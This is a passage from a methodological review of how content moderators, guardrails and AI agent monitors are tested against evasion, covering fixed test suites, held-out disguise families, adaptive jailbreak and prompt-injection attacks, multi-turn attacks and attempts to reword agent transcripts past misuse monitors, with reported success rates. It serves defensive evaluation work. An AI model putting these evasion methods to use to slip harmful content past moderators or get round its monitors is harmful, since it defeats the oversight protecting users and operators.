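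The two BERT detectors had almost the same F1 scores, 70.8 and 70.3, on held-out tweets from their own datasets. On HateCheck they had different weaknesses. The detector with less training data correctly classified 20.6% of neutral statements that mention a protected group, compared with 58.7% for the other detector. The detector with more training data correctly classified 37.1% of the cases that mention disabled people, compared with 71.0% for the other. The sentences differed between groups only in the group's name, so the name must have caused the difference in accuracy between groups.

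Most HateCheck cases come from templates filled in with the names of seven groups, so a test with 140 cases is probably 20 sentences repeated seven times. Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group, which suggests that it usually classified all seven versions of a sentence the same way. It caught all 140 cases in one of the tests of threatening language. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate for such threats would be about 2% if those cases were independent, but about 14% if they count as only 20 independent cases.

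Röttger and colleagues warn that passing one of the tests shows that a moderator lacks a particular weakness, but not that it moderates well in general. They recommend using HateCheck to supplement testing on real posts.

The design has proved easy to reuse. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, and it adapts the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) used this suite of 36,582 cases to test ChatGPT, which was released after the original HateCheck.

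### Holding back some attack families

Developers can train a moderator on any disguise they know about. If they then test it on the same disguise, a good score shows that the training worked but is little evidence of how the moderator handles other disguises. A held-out design therefore divides the attack families into two groups, one that developers may use in training and one that the tester uses to score the moderator.

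The training and test sets have to use different families of disguise. If developers train a system on some misspelled posts and test it on others, they are testing it on a kind of disguise it has already seen.

Researchers have studied this design most closely with images. Most defences for image classifiers protect against imperceptible changes to individual pixels, and developers usually train and test against the same attack. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, created 19 other attacks, such as warping an image or adding snow. They scored classifiers on eight that developers are not allowed to use, and left the other 11 for tuning defences.

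Only the kinds of attack are fixed in this benchmark. The attacker can see inside the classifier and adjusts each image to fool it, so the images themselves are different for every classifier. The main score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks,

UA2 = (1/8) Σ Acc(A),

where Acc(A) is the classifier's accuracy against attack A at a medium strength. A study with human participants checked that people could still recognise the images at that strength. The table shows the percentage of images that four of the classifiers got right.

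| | Small pixel changes | Average over the eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained against pixel changes | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against pixel changes | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |

Training ResNet-50 against pixel changes raised its accuracy on that attack by 38.9 percentage points, but raised its average accuracy on the unseen attacks by only 8.4. The larger ConvNeXt-V2 had no such training and failed completely against pixel changes, but did almost twice as well as the trained ResNet-50 on the unseen attacks. Accuracy against the known attack therefore poorly predicted accuracy against the others.

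The average also overstates how well the classifiers would do against an adversary who could choose among the eight attacks. Such an adversary would pick the one that works best, and against that one the best classifier in the table was right only 2.5% of the time.

Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues later came closer to content moderation in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023). The team, mostly at Google, used ordinary editing operations, such as overlays and colour changes, to build 22 ways of disguising an image. They say these resemble disguises people had used to get past Google's image filters. Developers can train on 19 of the 22, and the other three are for testing. Unlike Kaufmann's team, they fixed the images in advance.

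Stimberg and colleagues score a classifier as correct on an image only if it recognises the image under all three held-out disguises. This is a small version of the worst-case miss rate defined earlier, with three rewrites of each item. The score can be much lower than the classifier's average accuracy. A classifier that is 80% accurate on each disguise could score anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how often its errors fall on the same images.

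After training on 19 disguises, even small classifiers became highly accurate on them, but they improved much less on three held-out disguises. Adding more disguises to the training data raised accuracy sharply when a new one resembled a held-out disguise, and otherwise made little difference. The held-out disguises combine elements of the training ones, which should have made them easier than entirely new disguises.

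Several large classifiers trained on none of the disguises did better on the held-out ones than a ResNet-200 trained on all 19. For this kind of task, a generally more capable model may therefore help more than a longer list of known attacks.

Training against small pixel changes had different results in the two image studies. It helped ResNet-50 a little against Kaufmann's attacks, but it made classifiers worse on Stimberg and colleagues' disguises. Those disguises often alter an image drastically, which may be why resistance to tiny changes didn't carry over. Whether a defence transfers seems to depend on how similar the attack families are, so a tester should say how the held-out families differ from the training ones.

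The classifiers in both studies had to recognise everyday things such as dogs and birds, and neither study used harmful images. The results therefore concern only recognition, while a real moderator also has to decide whether what it recognises breaks a rule.

### Checking that the harm survives

Changing a harmful text to disguise it can remove the harm. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a program replaced the insults in a comment about a city's leaders with compliments. The detector correctly passed the new version, so counting it as a successful evasion would make the detector look worse than it is.

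If a share v of the altered items is still harmful, the measured miss rate is

vm + (1 − v)q,

where m is the miss rate on the items that are still harmful and q is the share of the now harmless items that the moderator passes. Suppose that a moderator misses 5% of harmful items and passes all harmless ones. If one altered item in five has lost its harm, the measured miss rate will be 24%.

The altered item also has to be understandable to its audience, so a check of this is most convincing when it uses the same kind of reader, whether people or an AI model. For HateCheck, five people judged each case, and the team removed the 22 cases on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, as well as all others from the same templates, for a total of 173 cases. Stimberg and colleagues looked at 50 examples of each disguise and accepted its settings if no more than two were unrecognisable.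 Under that limit, 4% of the images for each disguise could be unusable, or up to 12% across the three held-out disguises, so even a perfect classifier might not score much above 88%.

Checking every item by hand isn't practical when programs generate them in large numbers. Zhu and colleagues, at Amazon, used 25 automated methods to alter toxic comments and tweets until one of three detectors misclassified them. This produced 936,742 items. They then filtered the items in four steps and had people check a random sample of 200 after each step.

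| Step | Items left | Still toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Remove exact duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Remove poor grammar | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Remove unnatural text | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Remove text no longer toxic | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Filtering removed 72% of the generated items, leaving about 264,000 in TaeBench, but much of what it removed was duplicates, which made up nearly half of the original items. In the last step, the team kept an item only if two language models both judged it still toxic.

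Most of the items removed in this last step were probably valid, which the percentages don't make obvious. By rough estimates from samples of 200, about 353,000 of the items were toxic before the step and about 249,000 afterwards, so the filter removed roughly 104,000 toxic items and only 33,000 harmless ones. At least one of the two models had failed to recognise each removed item as toxic, which makes the valid ones some of the most interesting for a test of evasion. An automated harm check, including the model-based one in EvoHarmBench, can therefore bring back the bias towards recognisable harm that the test was meant to avoid.

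The grammar and naturalness filters may also remove realistic evasions, since people who post abuse don't always write well.

Even after filtering, about 6% of the items were not toxic, which distorts the results most for moderators with low miss rates. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, missed 8.9% of the altered Jigsaw comments. If about 6% of the altered comments were not toxic and NeMo passed all of those, its true miss rate was about 3.3%. The same correction would lower the miss rate of an early version of Llama Guard only from 77.2% to about 76%.

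Zhu and colleagues also altered harmless comments until a detector wrongly labeled them toxic. NeMo blocked 60.3% of the altered Jigsaw comments, while Llama Guard blocked 3.5%. So although NeMo had a low miss rate, it often blocked harmless text of this kind.

Training on the altered toxic items reduced misses. A detector based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, missed 75.0% of the altered test items after ordinary training and 14.6% after training that included TaeBench. For a second detector, detoxify, the miss rate fell from 54.3% to 23.3%. F1 on ordinary comments changed by less than two percentage points.

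However, training on an unfiltered sample of the same size worked almost as well, with miss rates of 16.6% and 22.9%, so filtering contributed little to training, though it makes a test easier to interpret. After training, the detectors also wrongly flagged more altered harmless comments. DistilBERT's false-positive rate on these comments rose from 56.4% to 75.1%, and detoxify's from 1.6% to 23.0%. Adding a balanced number of altered harmless examples to the training data lowered those rates to 53.0% and 4.0% and kept nearly all of the improvement on toxic text.

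The training and test items came from the same 25 methods, so the detectors were tested on new items from familiar attack families. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as robustness to unseen attacks. Given the results for the image disguises, the gain on an unfamiliar family could be much smaller.

### Plain questions and jailbreaks together

A test that contains only disguised harm can also mislead. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark that varies both the severity of a request and its disguise. Requests are harmless, borderline or harmful, and each can be plain or a jailbreak. It has 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks belong to three families, which change the encoding of the text, wrap it in a story or use another AI model to rewrite it.

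The researchers tested five specialised guardrails and compared them with general-purpose AI models that they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The table shows the results for the guardrails and for GPT-4, which performed best.

| | Plain harmful prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
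| Lakera | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

The paper's summary swaps the first two columns, but this seems to be a mistake. The figures given here match the paper's description of its findings and its separate results for plain questions in each category of harm.

LLM Guard caught about 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the plain harmful questions, including those about weapons of mass destruction. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such systems recognise the patterns of familiar jailbreaks without understanding the harm. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard also failed on jailbreaks that only changed the encoding of the text.

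These results don't necessarily mean that the guardrails are faulty. A detector built only to spot jailbreaks could miss every harmful question asked plainly and still work as intended, provided the operator has something else to catch those questions. But its score on jailbreaks wouldn't measure how well it detects harm in general.

Harmless questions written as jailbreaks help to show whether a detector responds to harm or to the disguise, because one that responds to the disguise will block them. Mariaccia and colleagues report that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard blocked many harmless prompts, especially those in jailbreak form. The very low false-positive rates in the summary therefore probably cover only plain prompts.

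GPT-4's lead may be slightly exaggerated, because the team also used GPT-4 to sort the prompts by severity. People checked the labels of the harmful and borderline prompts. If they checked the harmless ones less carefully, GPT-4 would have had an advantage on those, though the team kept a separate evaluation set to limit the problem. In the expert advice category, no system caught half of the harmful prompts, and GPT-4 caught 30%. When every system does badly on one category, disagreement about what counts as harmful is a likely reason.

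The comparison also covers models and guardrails that newer versions have replaced. The grid remains useful because it can show whether a new moderator detects harm, disguise or both.

### Recent tests with unfamiliar forms

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, tested how AI models respond when a harmful request takes the form of a literary or philosophical exercise. They instructed a language model to rewrite requests from an existing safety benchmark in five styles while keeping the harmful goal. Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Success rates for the five styles ranged from 36.8% to 64.7%.

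This resembles what Golchin and Wetter found when they rewrote openly harmful requests in neutral language. As in their study, the rewriting changed more than the wording. Each request also came with an analytical task, so the results can't show how much of the increase was due to style and how much to the task.

The benchmark measures whether models refuse, and a separate moderator might have blocked some of the requests. But if a model responds to a rewritten request with the harmful information, the request must still have conveyed its goal. Testing only a moderator can't confirm this, because the moderator might allow a request whose harm was removed by the rewriting.

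This result depends on judging the answers correctly. Three AI models voted on each answer, and people decided the uncertain cases. The standard was fairly loose, since an answer could count as unsafe if it engaged positively with an unsafe request. One of the three judges was the model that wrote the rewrites. Still, the same procedure found a very low rate of unsafe answers to the original requests, so a general tendency to call answers unsafe can't explain the gap between the original and rewritten requests.

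The gap varied greatly between developers. The success rate rose by 14 percentage points, to 16.7%, for Anthropic's models and by 72.5 points for Moonshot AI's. Unfamiliar style raised the rate for every developer's models, but much less for some, which suggests that training or other safeguards can reduce the effect.

When a moderator misses a harmful post on a platform, it matters whether people can still read it. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tested 13 commercial and open-source moderators on harmful messages whose visual presentation makes them clear to people but not to software that processes only the characters. Human participants recognised the harm more than 86% of the time, while the moderators detected less than 1% of the messages.

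Yang and colleagues used two rounds of human testing to choose forms that people could read, which checks readability more directly than asking another language model. Their test isn't entirely fixed, because the attacker could query the moderator three times and change the presentation after a failed attempt. But three attempts are very few, so the moderators' near-total failure suggests that they had little defence against this kind of disguise.

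*Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) reported an even more extreme result with ToxASCII, a benchmark of toxic text drawn as pictures made of characters. The attacks succeeded every time against all the language models and moderation tools tested. This is strong evidence of a weakness, but the benchmark can't be used to rank those systems until some of them start to catch part of the text.

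Moderators could catch both kinds of visual disguise by blocking anything with an unusual layout. That would also block poems, tables and harmless pictures made of text, so a fair test of an improved moderator would need to include some of these.

Visual disguises matter less when the target is an AI model than when it is a person, because a model that reads only the characters may also fail to understand the request. Results for one audience may therefore not hold for the other.

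### When the test becomes public

Once a test suite is public, the disguises in it become known forms of harm, like the items in any published corpus. People trying to evade the moderator can also see which forms its developers have probably covered.

Training a detector on a test suite's disguises can greatly raise its score. In TaeBench, DistilBERT's miss rate fell by 60 percentage points after training on items made by the same methods as the test items. It had mainly learned to handle 25 known methods, but the second score alone could make it seem fairly robust. Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers write extra training examples like the HateCheck cases their moderator got wrong. This is a sensible way to fix a weakness, but afterwards the same tests are much weaker evidence that the moderator can handle anything else.

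Holding back attack families doesn't solve this permanently. Stimberg and colleagues released their three held-out disguises as finished images, without the code that makes them. That makes the disguises harder to reproduce, but the test still depends on developers following the rule against training on them. A tester can avoid relying on that rule by keeping some families private, but then other researchers can't check the results, and even a private suite needs occasional updating.

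A failure on a public suite is still informative. If a moderator passes a clearly harmful message whose disguise has been public for years, the weakness is real and an adversary could easily know about it. An operator can find the weakness before release without designing an attack.

Fixed suites also take little computing to run. Zhu and colleagues needed about 30 hours of computing to run 20 of their methods against a single detector when they started from toxic comments, and more than 400 hours when they started from harmless ones. Another team can test its moderator on the finished items without repeating that work, and can rerun the test after each update to see which disguises the moderator has started to miss.

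## Tests in which the attack adapts to the moderator

In an adaptive test, the attacker tries again when an item is blocked. The result therefore depends partly on how capable the attacker is, what it can see of the moderator and how long it is allowed to continue.

### The loop

The tester starts with a harmful item and an attacker, which can be a person, a search program or a language model. The attacker proposes a changed version of the item. The tester submits this version to the moderator, checks separately whether it is still harmful, and combines the two results into a score. The attacker uses the score to revise its proposal, and the loop continues until the attacker succeeds or uses up its budget.

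An attacker scored only on getting past the moderator could succeed by removing the harm. If a language model judges whether the harm remains, the attacker may learn to fool that model too, so Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand.

They describe many published attacks on language models as versions of this loop. Gradient methods require access to the target model's internal calculations and use them to estimate which changes would help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores of its earlier attempts, and search methods keep the most promising attempts and vary them. Both can work from a numerical score or even from the decision alone.

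In some tests, the attacker works on each item separately, and the result is the share of items for which it found at least one rewrite that gets past the moderator. This share estimates the worst-case miss rate defined earlier. In other tests, the attacker looks for one strategy it can reuse on many items, as a spammer might.

### EvoHarmBench

Jian and colleagues designed EvoHarmBench to test shared strategies. It contains 5,002 evasive posts from Chinese platforms, about 1,000 in each of five categories: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and adverts that lure users to other sites. Two professional content reviewers independently recorded each post's category, plain meaning and method of disguise, and a third checked their work. The team then sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25, capping the size so that a few very common tricks wouldn't dominate the results.

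For each cluster, a language model rewrites all the posts according to one strategy. The score of a strategy s on a cluster X is

Score(s; X) = (1/|X|) Σ bₓcₓ, for all x in X,

where bₓ is 1 if the moderator passes the rewritten version of post x and 0 if it blocks it, and cₓ is a model's rating of how recognisable the original harmful intent still is. Suppose that a cluster has 20 posts and that 12 of the rewrites pass, with an average rating of 0.75. The strategy's score is then 12 × 0.75 / 20 = 0.45.

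After each of the 12 rounds, a model diagnoses the failures, for example by deciding whether the rewrites were too obvious or too obscure, and proposes a new strategy. The new strategy replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same posts. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, also rewrites the posts and rates the harm. Jian and colleagues chose it because it is less cautious than the leading models and so completes most of these tasks.

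The table shows results for seven leading general-purpose models acting as moderators. A rewrite counts as a success if it passes and its harm rating is at least 0.5.

| Moderator | Unchanged posts missed | Successful rewrites after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
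| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The average miss rate on the unchanged posts was already high, probably because people had written them to get past a moderator. Adaptation roughly doubled the rate, which rose mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off.

The test on unchanged posts still ranked the seven moderators well. The four that missed the most unchanged posts were also the four weakest after adaptation, in the same order, and the other three were almost tied. These results alone would have helped an operator choose between the moderators, but the operator would have greatly underestimated how much a persistent attacker could get through.

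The attacker succeeded least often with abuse, at an average rate of 62.5%, and most often with pornography, at 91.7%. In one cluster of posts that directed readers to social media contacts, the moderators missed none of the unchanged posts but 94.2% of the rewrites. The 94.2% figure is uncertain because the cluster results don't match the category averages. The most vulnerable pornography cluster is listed at 88.0%, which is below the stated average for all pornography clusters.

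Jian and colleagues also tested whether training on ordinary moderation data would help. They trained three small models on 5,000 real platform posts, half of them harmful, from the same five categories. The attack success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model and rose slightly for the other two, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. They conclude that what a model learns from static data transfers only weakly to defending against an attacker who adapts.

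That may be right, but the experiment wasn't a strong test of it. The training taught the models to answer yes or no to a general question about risk, while the test gave them detailed rules for each category and asked for a reason. The comparison with unchanged posts covers only the seven larger models, so it isn't clear whether the training helped the small ones catch even unchanged posts.

### How much the EvoHarmBench result depends on the attacker

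The moderators in EvoHarmBench had to give a brief reason for each decision, and the attacker could read it. People posting on a platform usually learn much less. The attacker also developed each strategy on the same posts used to measure its success, so a strategy that happened to suit those 25 or fewer posts would look more successful than it would be on new ones.

A further experiment partly addresses both points. For each of three moderators, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 rewrites from the final round and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded, compared with 72.3% to 76.6% against the moderator the attacker had worked on. The three moderators had missed 31.7% to 37.1% of the original posts. Rewrites tuned to a different moderator therefore raised the miss rate by about 14 to 21 percentage points, roughly 40% to 50% of the increase under full adaptation.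 The rest seems to have come from tuning to the particular moderator. The attacker had developed its strategies on these same posts, so success on new posts might be lower.

The choice of attacking model made an even larger difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the attack success rate was 73.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% for Qwen3-32B and 12.3% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused, wrote something harmless or gave a warning for 79.5% of the posts. About 60% of its proper rewrites succeeded.

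Gemini had missed 37.1% of the posts when nobody changed them, so an attacker could have done three times as well as GPT-5.5 by resubmitting the originals. If GPT-5.5 had been the only attacker, readers could easily have mistaken its low success rate for evidence of a robust moderator. Testing the unchanged posts too guards against this mistake, because an attack that does worse than no attack is clearly too weak. The fall to 39.9% is harder to interpret, because the replacement model also took over rating the harm and may have rated it more strictly.

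People checked some of these ratings. Jian and colleagues sampled equal numbers of rewrites rated above and below the threshold, drawing from all 13 moderators in the study, and kept the 438 that had passed moderation. People agreed with the model on 228 (84%) of the 272 rewrites it rated as still harmful. They also thought that 128 (77%) of the 166 it rated as no longer harmful were still harmful. Because the model missed so much harm, Jian and colleagues treat their success rates as lower bounds.

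The figures don't quite support that claim. If the same proportions held for the seven leading moderators, people would recognise the harm in 84% of the rewrites counted as successes, or about 67% of all rewrites. Some of the other 19.7% of rewrites also passed with their harm intact, but the true rate would exceed the reported 80.3% only if nearly all of them had passed moderation, and it would be only about 83% if they all had. Still, even 67% is well above the 38.4% for unchanged posts.

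EvoHarmBench contains no harmless posts, so it doesn't penalise overblocking, though the instructions to the moderators discouraged it. For adverts, moderators were told to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, and to allow vague invitations to get in touch. Jian and colleagues point out that the instructions were the same before and after rewriting, so leniency alone can't explain the increase. But some rewrites may have made contact details so unclear that passing the posts was correct under those instructions. Moderators given stricter instructions might have caught more rewrites, and testing them on harmless posts with unusual spellings would show how much they overblocked.

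### Defences that had seemed almost perfect

Researchers working on image classifiers had encountered this problem years earlier. A new defence would resist the existing attacks, then fail when somebody designed an attack for it. Nasr and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers broke published defences with variants of simple, known attacks. One is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), whose title refers to defences that hide the information gradient attacks rely on. Another is by Tramèr and colleagues (2020).

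Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in defences for language models. They tested 12, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in the original evaluations. For each one, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it to the defence and ran it with plenty of computing power. The table shows the results of their automated attacks.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Adaptive attack success |
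|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for all three |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A secret check for hijacking | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

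Fixed and adaptive attacks can produce very different results against the same model. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore prompt injections, and the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time. An adaptive search on the same benchmark succeeded 96% of the time.

The results for filters are the most relevant to moderators. Three of the four filters are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth is a commercial product from Google. The attacker saw each filter's verdict and confidence score. To succeed, an injection had to get past the filter and make the AI agent behind it carry out the attacker's instruction.

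Many of the successful injections read like ordinary workplace messages and contained nothing obviously harmful. A filter that blocked such text would also block many real messages, and the filters already had higher false-positive rates than the other defences. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

These results are strong evidence that the original tests were inadequate, because one working attack is enough to disprove a claim that a defence stops nearly all attacks. They don't show how often ordinary attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues didn't limit the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also followed each defence's original test procedure as far as possible, so the success rates aren't comparable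 between defences.

MELON is a defence that runs an agent twice, the second time with a different task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this and 95% of the time when the attacker had full details of the method. A developer who assumes that a defence will stay secret may therefore overestimate how well it works, although secrecy didn't help much in this case.

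*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of the same 12 defences with two small language models and found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. For each defence, it compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. With one model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With the other, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed rate. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against three defences, including MetaSecAlign and PIGuard, that had done well against fixed attacks.

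Even this smaller gap may be an overestimate. He and colleagues measured fixed attacks on 420 cases but ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable because running every attack on every case would have cost too much. Fixed attacks might succeed more often on those 40 than on the full set. If they succeeded on 35% of them, for example, the average gap for the first model would be about 7 points instead of 20. A fairer comparison would use the same 40 cases for both. The sample is also small. A success rate of 50% on 40 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 66%.

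These tests measure success more reliably than EvoHarmBench does. AgentDojo uses a check specific to each task to establish whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending a message, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a text.

He and colleagues made the comparison to support their own defence. They trained a model to check whether its next action follows from what the user asked for, using attacks from a model rewarded for both variety and success. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against this defence, and the average success rates for the two models were 2.9% and 3.8%. These results are much better evidence than a low score against fixed attacks. But the developers chose the six attacks themselves, and outside researchers may find others that work. Nasr and colleagues did so for defences whose developers had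 also tested them with optimised attacks.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

With a chatbot, an attacker can also adapt within a single conversation, by responding to a refusal or building up to a request over several messages. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared this kind of attack with single prompts on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang did the study for Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in showing that AI models need protection. Like the Scale AI leaderboard, it measured what the models themselves refuse, without a separate moderator.

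According to Cisco, single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several messages succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% with several messages. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%, and the rates for Anthropic's models rose from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%. The highest rate, 88%, was for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched off. Switching it on cut the rate by more than 40 percentage points, so a result for one configuration of a model may not apply to another.

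All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks over several messages better than single prompts. Single prompts succeeded relatively often against Nova 2 Lite, but attacks over several messages succeeded about 8% of the time, the lowest rate among the 15 models.

This is surprising, because an attacker who may send several messages can always stop after one. If both tests had used the same harmful goals and opening prompts, and had counted any success during the conversation, the longer attacks could hardly have done worse. So the two tests must have differed in more than the number of messages. The single prompts may have used tricks that worked especially well on the Nova models, or the longer attacks may have started too cautiously to get anything harmful out of them. Differences in the prompts could also explain some of the gap between the two rates for the other models.

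Conley and Chang found that their two tests ranked the models differently, while the fixed and adaptive tests in EvoHarmBench ranked them nearly the same. One likely reason is that both EvoHarmBench tests started from the same posts. To measure how much adaptation adds, a tester should start the fixed and adaptive attacks from the same material. Conley and Chang's comparison is better suited to showing that a model can do well on one kind of attack and badly on another.

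### Low success rates and refusals

Adaptive attacks sometimes succeed less than half the time. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table shows the success rates.

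| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated revision of one prompt (partial runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Search over many prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed disguises included encodings, split requests and standard role-play scenarios. Each request appeared in six disguises, for a total of nearly 47,000 attempts per model. The table gives the success rate per attempt, which slightly understates how well the fixed disguises worked. Counted per request, they succeeded at most 1.0% of the time with Opus 4.8 and 0.2% with Fable 5. The adaptive search still succeeded on at least eight times as many requests with Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many with Fable 5.

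All six disguises were already well known, so these models had probably learned to deal with them. This helps operators, because attackers can no longer rely on old tricks against the best models. It also means that a test made up of those tricks would have missed nearly all the failures Franco found.

The search was fairly limited, with at most a few dozen prompts for each request, all written by an open-weight model without human help. About half of its successes against the two Fable models came at the first step. Franco concludes that further searching would bring diminishing returns. This is plausible for this attacker, but a more capable one might keep finding new approaches.

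The rate also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. For Opus 4.8, the combined rate for the search and the persuasive rewrites was 10.4% when one judge was enough, 5.8% when four had to agree, and 1.4% when all five did.

Feedback from the model hardly helped the attack on Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewrite of each request succeeded nearly as often as the search, so a fixed test with enough newly written persuasive prompts would have revealed most of the weakness. At least for this model, the old fixed disguises fell short more because they lacked new wording than because they didn't adapt.

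Franco's most useful finding is that the models often returned an empty response, which can never count as harmful. Fable 5 did this much more often than the other two. The next table separates the effect of empty responses from the rest. The shares in its first row follow from the two success rates.

| Search over many prompts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests with a response | about 84% | about 52% | about 72% |
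| Success rate, all requests | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, requests with a response | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Over all requests, Fable 5 looks considerably more robust than Opus 4.8, but there is almost no difference among the requests that got a response. For the persuasive rewrites, counting only requests that got a response changes little, with rates of 3.07%, 0.69% and 9.50%, so Fable 5 seems harder to persuade than the others.

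An operator can rightly count an empty response as a successful block, because it prevents a harmful answer. But a model that returned empty responses to 99% of all requests would have an attack success rate of at most 1%, even if it answered every remaining harmful request. Franco's tests included only harmful requests, so they can't show whether Fable 5 also returns empty responses to harmless ones.

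Looking only at answered requests can also mislead, because the models may not have answered the same ones. Fable 5 may have ignored the most blatant requests and answered the best disguised. If so, a similar success rate among answered requests would mean that Fable 5 did better on harder material. To check this, a tester could compare the models on the requests that all of them answered, and add a matching set of harmless requests to measure how many each model ignores.

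The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on requests involving child safety, and a stronger attacker should have worsened its results in every category.

### Monitors that judge actions

An adaptive attack can also fail because the test gives the attacker very little to change. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) introduces a collection of about 6,200 transcripts in which AI agents carry out tasks. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In others, a prompt injection reaches the agent through a tool it uses, such as email. A monitor, a moderator that reads the transcript as it develops, has to flag the harmful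 ones.

The researchers took the first 40 transcripts of each type that a monitor had flagged and gave a language model up to five attempts to get each one past the monitor. After each failure, the model received the location of the flag and the reason for it. It could reword the agent's comments on its own work and, in the injection cases, the text that carried the malicious instruction, but it couldn't change what the agent did.

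After rewording, a monitor that judged the overall purpose of the tasks missed five of the 40 injection cases and two of the 40 split requests. One that judged the agent's latest action missed two injection cases and no split requests. When the researchers set this monitor's threshold to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, it missed no injection cases and one split request. The rewording kept the harm in at least 87% of attempts, so most of the attacker's failures did not happen because the rewording removed the harm.

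With no evasions in 40 cases, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of this attack is about 7%. The threshold for injections was also unusually strict. The monitor rated suspicion from 1 to 10, and any average score of 1.2 or more triggered an alert.

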